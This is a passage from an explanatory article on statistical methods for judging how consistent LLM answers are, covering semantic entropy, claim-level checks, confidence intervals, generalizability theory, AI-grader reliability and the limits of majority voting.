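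The grouping software can split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that don't. On short factual answers, these mistakes seem fairly rare. An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that the grouping was 94% accurate. Most errors were splits between long-winded ways of saying "I don't know". *Anchor and Check* (2026) checked 200 pairs of answers that a small NLI model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

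Extra detail can make answers that agree look different. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to name the capital of Australia. Several answers correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. A short answer doesn't imply those details, so the software put the answers into separate groups, and measured agreement was close to the lowest possible. The solution was to extract the short answer from each reply and compare only that. With computer code, the opposite happens. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), an NLI model put all the programs for a prompt into one group on more than 80% of prompts in two programming languages, so it could not separate working programs from broken ones.

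Another option is to ask an LLM whether two answers mean the same thing. This is more flexible because the instructions can specify which differences matter. For the contract, the team could ask whether two replies agree about the fee and tell the LLM to ignore everything else. However, making so many LLM calls is expensive, especially for measures such as kappa, which also need comparisons between randomly paired answers.

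In *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) compared all of these methods on medical terms. They swapped terms for synonyms and replaced a known share with different concepts, so they knew the true agreement. The best embedding, NLI and LLM methods clearly beat exact matching and word overlap, though some weaker ones did no better than counting the letters that differ. Embeddings had difficulty distinguishing similar concepts. Wullschleger and colleagues recommend NLI as a compromise between accuracy and cost. Nearly all the methods were less accurate when true agreement was high, which makes it harder to confirm that a model is very consistent.

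### Semantic entropy

Once the answers are in groups, *semantic entropy* summarizes how widely they spread. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, then:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The result is in *nats*, the unit used with the natural logarithm, and is zero when all answers mean the same thing. Suppose the ten replies about the contract are all worded differently. The table shows how much the entropy depends on how they are grouped.

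| Grouping of the ten replies | Group sizes | Entropy in nats | Equally common answers with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording on its own | Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Correct grouping by meaning | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| "No" merged with "yes" by mistake | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Every "yes" on its own because of extra details | Seven groups of 1, then 2, 1 | 2.16 | 8.7 |

The last column is $e^H$, which is easier to interpret than $H$ in nats. The correct grouping has about the same spread as 2.2 equally common answers. The last two rows show how NLI mistakes can distort the measure. A wrong merge hides both "no" answers and makes the model look more consistent than it is. The Canberra problem makes the model look less consistent, with seven matching answers looking almost like seven different ones.

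Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Their original version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave to its text, but users often can't see these probabilities. A 2024 version uses only the counts, as in the table. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of these methods by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), reports that both versions tend to underestimate the true entropy. A low value does not by itself show that the answer is correct.

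Semantic entropy also treats all differences between groups of answers as equally large. "Yes, from March" and "yes, from April" count as being as far apart as "yes" and "no". Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that this makes it less effective as answers get longer, and propose a measure that uses the similarity of each pair of answers. Semantic entropy also doesn't show what the answers were. Seven "no", two "yes" and one "depends" would give 0.80 as well, so a team making a decision should also look at the groups and their sizes.

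### Checking each claim against the other runs

A long reply may contain twenty claims, and two long replies almost never imply each other completely. Claim-level methods therefore split one reply into separate claims and look for each claim in the other runs. In *IUQ* (2026), the basic score for a claim $c$ is the share of the $N$ sampled replies $R^k$ that imply it:

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R^k \Rightarrow c]$$

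The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the reply implies the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the team checks one of its "yes" replies against the other nine.

| Claim in the reply | Other runs that imply it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The notice period is 60 days | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| The team can leave early without a fee | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
| Notice must go by registered post | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |

The average for the whole reply is 0.59, but the separate scores are more useful because they show that the team should check the contract for the rule about registered post before relying on that rule.

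In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to measure agreement between free-text answers, using biographies and factual texts from five models. The simplest method checks each claim in a reply directly against the other replies. A graph-based method collects the claims from all the replies and maps which replies support which claims. The third method, which builds on the 2024 work on semantic entropy, turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how much those answers agree.

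The table gives approximate costs for a reply with 25 claims and ten further runs, except that the question method uses six new answers per question instead of the ten runs. The last column gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct claim above an incorrect one in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A value of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Comparisons | Extra LLM outputs | Correct claim ranked higher |
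|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against whole replies | 250 | 11 | 0.79 |
| Graph of claims and replies | 750 | 31 | 0.80 |
| Questions about each claim | 125 | 176 | 0.65 |

The simplest method did about as well as the graph method and much better than the question method, which needed by far the most LLM outputs. The simplest method also gained very little from more than about five further runs. Bouchard and colleagues explain the question method's weakness with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Asked "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model may correctly answer "comedian", "writer" or "presenter", so its answers can disagree even though the claim is true. A more specific question, such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", reveals the answer.

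Claim scores can also be used to edit a reply. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. They warn that the shortened text may seem more trustworthy than it is, because readers no longer see which claims were uncertain. A group judging the reply would probably do better with the full text, with the lower-scoring claims marked.

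### Do the automatic measures match what people see?

Researchers often test these measures by checking whether they predict correct answers. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether the measures match people's judgement of how similar the answers are. They divided 50 questions about short stories and 50 real prompts from chatbot users among three small open models from Meta, Google and Mistral, and collected ten answers to each prompt. Removing duplicates left 2,938 different pairs of answers.

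The 2,976 US-based participants each rated five pairs of answers on a scale from 0 ("completely dissimilar") to 5 ("completely equivalent"). Wu and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest rating for each pair and averaged the rest. They then averaged the results across all of a prompt's pairs to get its human consistency score. No participant judged the model's consistency by looking at ten answers together.

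The scale also gives partial credit, a score of 1, to two texts that are "not equivalent, but are on the same topic." If raters gave 5 to the 22 matching pairs of contract replies and 1 to the other 23, the contract question would score 2.96 out of 5, or 59% of the maximum, although only 49% of the pairs agree about the fee.

Wu and colleagues compared human ratings with BLEU, ROUGE and two embedding measures: BERTScore, which matches the texts word by word, and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which compares whole texts. For single pairs, USE had the highest overall rank correlation with the ratings, 0.75, though BERTScore did better for the Mistral model. The researchers then scored each answer against the other nine and also tested semantic entropy. USE again had the highest correlation of the existing measures, about 0.80. All the pairwise measures matched the human ratings better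 on the story questions than on the real prompts.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a measure that doesn't need repeated runs. From the model's token scores and probabilities, they calculated four indicators of its certainty and took the average, sum, minimum and maximum of each over the whole answer. None of these 16 values matched the human ratings as well as USE did. They then fitted a weighted combination of all 16, the *ensemble*, to the human ratings. It reached 0.82, about the same as the 0.81 for USE, the best existing measure. The ensemble avoids comparing many answers, but it needs the model's internal scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

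Wu and colleagues conclude that automatic measures typically don't align well with human judgement, and call for more evaluation by people. That seems a little too negative for a correlation of 0.8. But a high correlation only means that a measure puts the answers in roughly the right order. It could still fail on the few pairs where a "not" reverses the meaning, and those would matter most to the contract team. The answers were short, averaging about 53 tokens, which may be why whole-text embeddings did so much better here than in the study by Qiu and colleagues.

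### Some questions get steadier answers than others

Agreement also depends on the type of question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), Siebers and Frantz had DeepSeek-V3 fill in a 44-question form about the use of data in one published research paper. They repeated this eight times, each time in a new chat, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. The average was 0.664, but it varied widely between types of question.

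| Type of question | What it asks for | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A fact with one correct answer, such as the paper's reference | 0.921 |
| Descriptive | What data or methods the researchers used | 0.750 |
| Evaluative | How good the reporting is | 0.586 |
| Explanatory | Why the researchers made a choice | 0.551 |

The differences came from the questions rather than from one unusual run, since the average for every pair of runs was between 0.631 and 0.700. Siebers and Frantz found a similar gap between "what" and "why" questions when they compared answers from four different models. The evidence is limited because they used a single paper and only one of the 44 questions was factual.

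The lower scores for "why" questions don't prove that the model gave conflicting reasons. There are more ways to word an explanation than a reference, and cosine similarity falls when the wording changes. Siebers and Frantz call this measure a coarse indicator of whether texts cover the same topic. In one of their comparisons, a person and DeepSeek both answered that a question was not applicable, but used quite different words. Comparing the claims in each explanation across runs would better show whether the reasons changed.

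Siebers and Frantz suggest using the type of question to decide where people should spend their time. Descriptive answers may need only a quick check, while explanations are worth comparing across several runs. The two questions with the least consistent answers mostly asked why something was missing or had not been used, which papers often don't explain. If the contract team gets a different reason for the fee in every run, it should check whether the contract gives one.

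## How many questions and runs does a sound estimate need?

The contract team might want to estimate the answer distribution for its own question, such as how often "yes" would come up if the team kept asking, or how often the model gets contract questions right in general. More runs of one prompt improve the first estimate but do little for the second, which improves mostly with the number of different questions the team tries.

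### Runs for a single question

A model's true rate is the share of "yes" answers it would give over an unlimited number of runs. Seven "yes" answers in ten runs suggest a true rate of 70%, but a model with a true rate of 50% would also give seven or more about 17% of the time. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of plausible rates. If many teams each did ten runs and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

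The simplest interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, here $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ for an observed share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs. This interval works badly when there are few runs. If ten runs all give "yes", the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%, even though the true share could be lower.

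The *Wilson interval*, which the American statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids this problem. It calculates the standard error from each candidate rate $p$ instead of from the observed share, and keeps every $p$ for which

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

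| "Yes" answers | Wilson interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 21 of 30 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.00 to 0.28 |

With ten runs, the team can't be confident that "yes" is the majority answer, because the interval extends below 0.50. Thirty runs with the same split would be enough. The last row shows that an answer that never appeared in ten runs could still turn up in more than a quarter of future runs. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

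The formula assumes that each run is a new draw from the same model, but this assumption can easily fail. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) reports that the service relaying requests to the models was storing replies, and at first 99.8% of repeat requests returned a stored copy. This would have made the models look perfectly consistent, but Anand noticed because the logs included an identifier for each response. The interval also can't account for later changes, such as the drop in Claude Opus 5's results between two collections a day apart.

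### Questions for a kind of work

For accuracy on contract questions in general, Rudd and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of questions:

$$n = \frac{z^2\, m(1-m)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $m$ is the expected accuracy and $\epsilon$ is the margin of error. If the team expects 80% accuracy and wants a margin of error of five percentage points, it needs about 246 questions. For a margin of 2.5 points, it needs about 983.

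This assumes one run per question. With repeated runs, the error has two parts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. Each question has its own true success rate, and these rates vary between questions with variance $\sigma_B^2$. Runs of the same question also vary around its rate, with an average variance of $\sigma_W^2$. Averaging $R$ runs divides only the variation within a question by $R$, so a question's average score has variance $\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/R$. Averaging over $Q$ independent questions then divides everything by $Q$:

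$$\text{Var}(\text{mean accuracy}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{QR}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding questions reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second. The table shows the effect for a between-question variance of 0.15 and a within-question variance of 0.10, which would fit a model that is right half the time overall.

| Questions | Runs per question | Total answers | Standard error |
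|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.071 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.041 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.022 |

If the team can collect 500 answers, running 500 questions once gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 11 points for running 50 questions ten times. Going from ten runs to a hundred on the same 50 questions barely narrows the margin.

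If the team treated its 500 answers to 50 questions as 500 independent results, it would calculate a standard error of 0.022, when the real one is 0.057. Using only the variation in the total between reruns gives an even smaller figure, 0.014, which is correct for these exact 50 questions but not for contract questions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on that kind of question in general *generalized accuracy*.

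Published results often confuse the uncertainty from reruns with the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) re-examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 computer tasks. The published intervals, which count only variation between reruns, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

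Repeated runs are still worthwhile when questions are expensive. Suppose a lawyer has to write and answer each test question, so that a new question costs 100 times as much as a run. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per question is

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of a question}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

With the variances above, that is about eight runs. Three runs would give a standard error only 4% higher for the same money.

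Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation within questions. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer to a true/false question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, each chance above one half becomes 1 and each one below becomes 0. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With a single run per question, the total variance is the same as before, but further runs can no longer reduce it.

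Ten questions about each of 50 contracts give less information than 500 independent questions, because a model that misreads a contract may get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

To compare two models, the team should give both the same questions and average the difference between their scores on each question. Some of the luck in choosing the questions then cancels out. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the estimated difference has half the variance it would have if each model got a separate set of questions of the same size.

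### Wording, versions and graders

So far, the team has used one wording and one model version, and checked the answers against a key. It could have chosen a different wording, version or way of checking. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational testing, treats such choices as further sources of variance. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts this theory with classical test theory, which puts all measurement error into one term.

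The theory works in two steps. A *G-study* varies the wording, grader and so on in a small pilot and estimates how much variance each contributes. A *D-study* puts these estimates into a formula to predict the error of larger designs. For $V$ wordings and $J$ graders, a simple version is

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean score}) \approx \frac{\sigma_B^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{QR}$$

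This leaves out combined effects, such as a grader that is strict only on one kind of question.

Suppose average accuracy varies between wordings with a variance of 0.002, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If all 500 questions use the same wording and are run once, the standard error is 0.050 instead of 0.022, and adding more questions cannot bring it below 0.045. If the team writes five wordings and uses each for 100 of the questions, the standard error falls to 0.030 with the same number of runs.

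Model versions can be treated the same way if the team wants a result that still holds after the next update. Testing one version gives a sample of one, so the team can learn how much versions differ only by repeating the test after each update. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands models recommend, uses a D-study to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models.

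The largest source of error varies from test to test. On AILuminate, a safety test, Messing had three LLMs grade other models' responses. The choice of grader, including its combined effects with questions and wording, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. Wording alone and repeated runs each contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, about 80% of the variance came from the questions and only 2.7% from wording. But Messing had excluded one wording that led to many cut-off answers because it didn't ask for a letter. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%.

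Leaving out a source of variation does more harm as the test grows. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Intervals based on one AI grader and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target value only 78% of the time instead of 95%. The extra data narrowed the intervals around the result for that one grader and wording, which differed from the average over all graders and wordings.

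A moderate design can achieve most of the possible reduction in standard error. On the safety test, Messing's D-study predicted that using three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Researchers can use a pilot to decide where to spend the money, but its results apply only to the wordings and graders it includes.

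If the aim is to rank models, a grader that is equally strict with everyone does no harm. The danger is a grader that favours particular models. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance that comes from real differences between models:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_{mq}^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_{mj}^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{QJ}}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mq}^2$ reflects models doing unusually well or badly on particular questions, $\sigma_{mj}^2$ reflects graders favouring particular models, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. With a single grader, adding questions shrinks the $\sigma_{mq}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ terms towards zero but does not reduce $\sigma_{mj}^2$, so the coefficient cannot exceed $\sigma_m^2/(\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mj}^2)$.

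Anand measured this ceiling with 350,000 AI judgements on four sets of prompts. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts, it was 0.798 for a panel of six current graders, just short of the conventional target of 0.8. No number of questions would bring a single grader to 0.8, but five graders would be enough. The other three sets could reach 0.8 with one grader. The ceiling depends heavily on which graders are on the panel. Adding three more, one deliberately weak and one outdated, lowered it to 0.600 on MT-Bench.

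The grading method also affects the ceiling, which rose to 0.986 when Anand's graders compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. However, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

### How far can a team trust an AI grader?

An AI grader is itself an LLM, so its verdicts can change from run to run. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, propose measuring this with *McDonald's omega*, a coefficient from psychological testing. It assumes that the score in run $i$ consists of an underlying judgement $t$ that all runs share, plus an error specific to that run:

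$$x_i = \lambda_i t + e_i$$

The *loading* $\lambda_i$ shows how strongly the run reflects the shared judgement. Let $L$ be the sum of the loadings over all runs, and $E$ the sum of the variances of the errors. If $t$ has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent of each other, then omega is

$$\omega = \frac{L^2}{L^2 + E}$$

Omega is the share of variance in the total score that comes from the shared judgement. With ten runs that each have a loading of 1 and an error variance of 2, omega is 100/120, or 0.83. With 100 such runs it is 0.98, even though each run is just as noisy. Omega, like total agreement, therefore means little unless the number of runs is also given.

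Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three small open models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times each. Omega was between 0.42 and 0.80 at temperatures above zero, depending on the model, temperature and type of question. Omega was about 0.99 when the same models only had to mark answers as correct or incorrect and could see a reference answer. This suggests that a clear, narrow grading task makes a model's judgments much more reliable.

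The exact values may be unreliable because the formula is for numerical scores, and the graders chose letters from A to E, which have no numerical order. If all 100 runs were equally informative, an omega of 0.70 would also mean a reliability of only about 0.02 for a single run, which seems implausibly low.

Even a correctly calculated omega does not show whether a grader's verdicts are right. At temperature zero, omega was exactly 1 for all three graders because every run repeated the same verdicts, right or wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains that coefficients like omega detect only random error. A grader that always prefers the first answer, or the longer one, can be perfectly reliable by this measure. Swapping the order of the answers reveals a preference for the first, because the grader then picks the other answer.

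Coefficients of this kind also depend on the answers being graded. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-point checklists, producing usable verdicts for 180 answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for a set of verdicts with no errors. In a simulation, Zhu kept the grader's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68.

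Zhu did not test omega, but omega is also a share of variance, so it should fall when all the answers are about equally good. Consistent with this, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found that omega was mostly lower on a set of questions where nearly all five answers were correct, which left the graders little to choose between.

Repeating one grading prompt also can't show whether the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore varies the prompt and treats each version like a question in an exam. This can separate sensitivity to wording from poor use of the rating scale. Zhu considers the method an improvement but objects to treating low reliability as proof that a model can't grade, because reliability still depends on the answers being graded.

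A more direct check is to have people mark a sample of the answers. In Zhu's test, comparing the grader's marks with people's showed that the grader accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A team could tell from these two figures that the grader is too lenient, but not from any value of omega or KR-20. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might fix many of the errors.

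### Matching the test to the work

A precise average can still mislead if the test contains a different mix of tasks from the team's work. Software engineers call the probability of each kind of task in actual use an *operational profile*. If tasks of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the work and the model's accuracy on them is $\theta_k$, the team can expect an overall accuracy of $\sum_k w_k\theta_k$.

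Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, give an example with two older models. GPT-4o was right on 91% of yes/no questions about short passages but only 55% of school exam questions about longer texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The expected accuracy depends on how common the exam questions are:

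| Share of exam questions in the work | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 50% | 73% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

A team would hardly notice a difference between the models if most of its questions were yes/no, but would notice it every day if few were. The 55% score may partly reflect the test set-up, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the same questions.

Dividing a test by kind of task leaves fewer questions for each. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deal with this using a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, in which related kinds of task share information. Each kind has its own accuracy, but the method assumes that accuracies within a domain, such as coding, cluster around a common average $\mu$. If the model gets $C$ of $N$ questions right, the estimate for given values of $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

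$$\frac{C + \mu\nu}{N + \nu}$$

where $\nu$ shows how tightly the accuracies cluster. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.80 and $\nu$ is 20. Two correct answers out of five then give an estimate of 0.72 instead of 0.40, because five questions are weak evidence that this kind of task is unusual. Forty out of 100 give 0.47. In practice, the method learns $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the results for the whole domain. It also repeats the calculation for a range of starting assumptions and reports a range of results, so that readers can see how much depends on those assumptions.

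In simulations with a known true reliability of 0.586, this method was about as accurate as simpler ones. Using the right profile helped more. With the smaller set of simulated data, using it instead of weighting by the number of test questions reduced a basic method's error from 0.013 to 0.008. For most teams, getting the profile right probably matters more than choosing an advanced method.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest building a profile by collecting logs of real requests, sorting them by kind of task, counting each kind, and updating the shares as new logs come in. They had no such logs, so they used the sizes of the test sets as a stand-in. Their method assumes that each task starts in a new chat, so its results may not apply to a long conversation in which one mistake leads to another.

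Weighting by frequency can hide expensive mistakes on rare tasks. If questions about early exit make up 2% of the contract team's work, getting every one wrong would lower the weighted accuracy by at most two percentage points. But one wrong answer could cost more than all the team's other errors combined, so these questions need a separate score and enough test questions to estimate it.

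## Do agreement and confidence show that an answer is correct?

A model can misread the contract the same way in all ten runs and answer "yes" each time, so high agreement is useful evidence only if the model tends to be right when its runs agree. Researchers can test both this and the model's confidence scores on questions with known answers.

### Why ten runs are not ten witnesses

A majority vote works well when the voters make their mistakes independently, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If eleven independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. Adding more such voters brings this ever closer to 100%, a result that goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785.

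Ten runs of one model resemble one adviser answering ten times, because they share the same training data, prompt and misconceptions. Each run varies randomly, but the chance that its answer is correct depends on the question, and for some questions that chance is below one half.

*Odds Law* (2026) works out what this does to a vote. Let $S$ stand for everything the voters share, including the question, and $p(S)$ for each voter's chance of being right given $S$. As the number of voters $n$ grows,

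$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(\text{majority wrong}) = P\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a model answers each of 80 yes/no questions correctly in 90% of runs, but each of 20 others correctly in only 20% of runs. A single run then gets 76% of the questions right on average. Taking the majority answer from eleven runs raises this to about 80%, because voting removes nearly all the errors on the 80 easier questions but makes the answers to the other 20 almost always wrong. Using a thousand runs would do no better.

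Correlation between voters gives another way to see the limit. If each voter is right with probability $p$ and the average correlation between two voters is $\rho$, then *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of $N$ voters who are right as

$$\text{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The share varies as much as it would with $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent voters, a number that never exceeds $1/\rho$. In the earlier example of planning a test, the variance was 0.15 between questions and 0.10 within them, so $\rho$ is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. Ten runs are then equivalent to about 1.6 independent voters, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 1.7.

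Real models can be even more repetitive. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to emulate individual voters, running each model five times per voter. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served group of voters. A higher temperature may not help much either. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

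### Where agreement does predict correctness

Agreement still gives some information about whether an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding calculated the rank correlation between the share of runs that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was correct. The correlation was positive but weak in all twelve comparisons, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and from 0.31 to 0.59 in mathematics.

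The number of possible answers probably explains part of this difference. Two runs that make unrelated mistakes in a calculation will rarely reach the same number, so matching numbers are fairly good evidence that the answer is correct. Two wrong runs will often match by chance when there are four options, and will always match when the only options are "yes" and "no". For the contract team, ten matching answers to "Is there a fee?" are therefore weaker evidence than ten matching answers to "How much is the fee, and which clause sets it?"

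Researchers use agreement to choose answers as well as to judge them. In a method called *self-consistency*, they run the model several times and keep the most common final answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, applied it to 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 runs from each of three open reasoning models. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time. The gains from voting can be small, though. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, tested a small open model, Phi-4, on 500 questions that require combining several facts. Phi-4 got 46.2% right with one low-temperature answer, 48.2% with a vote over three runs and 49.6% with a vote over five. The margin of error was about four points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

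Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that none of five ways of combining answers to yes/no questions consistently beat a single run. They ran five open models 25 times on questions about common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. The methods included a plain majority, a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence, and a rule that picks whichever answer is more popular than the models predicted. On future events, all five methods did about as well as guessing.

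Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.7% on the expert questions, where a coin toss would get 50%. They attribute this to a systematic tendency toward wrong answers. But the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators accepted a question only if leading models did badly on it, so that selection may explain much of the low accuracy. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also argue that voting succeeds in mathematics because a program can check the answers. But self-consistency needs no such check, and a better explanation seems to be that wrong numerical answers tend to differ from one another.

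Even where agreement is a poor reason to trust an answer, it can save money by showing when to stop running the model. Ding simulated a rule that stopped once the runs had reached a clear consensus. The rule needed about 20 runs per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### Errors that repeat in every run

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning in the model's greedy output and in 15 further runs. Tan and colleagues counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but about as many self-consistent errors as the small ones, or slightly more. Repeating a question would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

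Tan and colleagues then tested whether semantic entropy could separate wrong answers from correct ones. When the wrong answers varied between runs, they had higher entropy than correct answers in 82% to 92% of comparisons. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, about as good as guessing or worse. These errors have zero entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less reliable.

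Ding found that the most consistent GPT-4.1 model was not the most trustworthy. The table shows that model's results on the science questions beside those of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini. The third row is from a separate comparison.

| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong in these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |

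If a team had accepted every GPT-4.1 answer with at least 80% agreement, almost half of them would have been wrong. Many of the errors persisted across different people's prompts. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement.

Some of that agreement came from the format of the questions. In a smaller test, Ding shuffled the answer options, and GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. A model biased towards option C can answer "C" fifty times regardless of what option C contains. Ding also warns that some questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would inflate the error rates.

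GPT-4.1 is an old model and, unlike most current models, does not write out long reasoning before answering. Ding's small check of newer Claude models, with ten runs on each of 48 science questions, showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper model, was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

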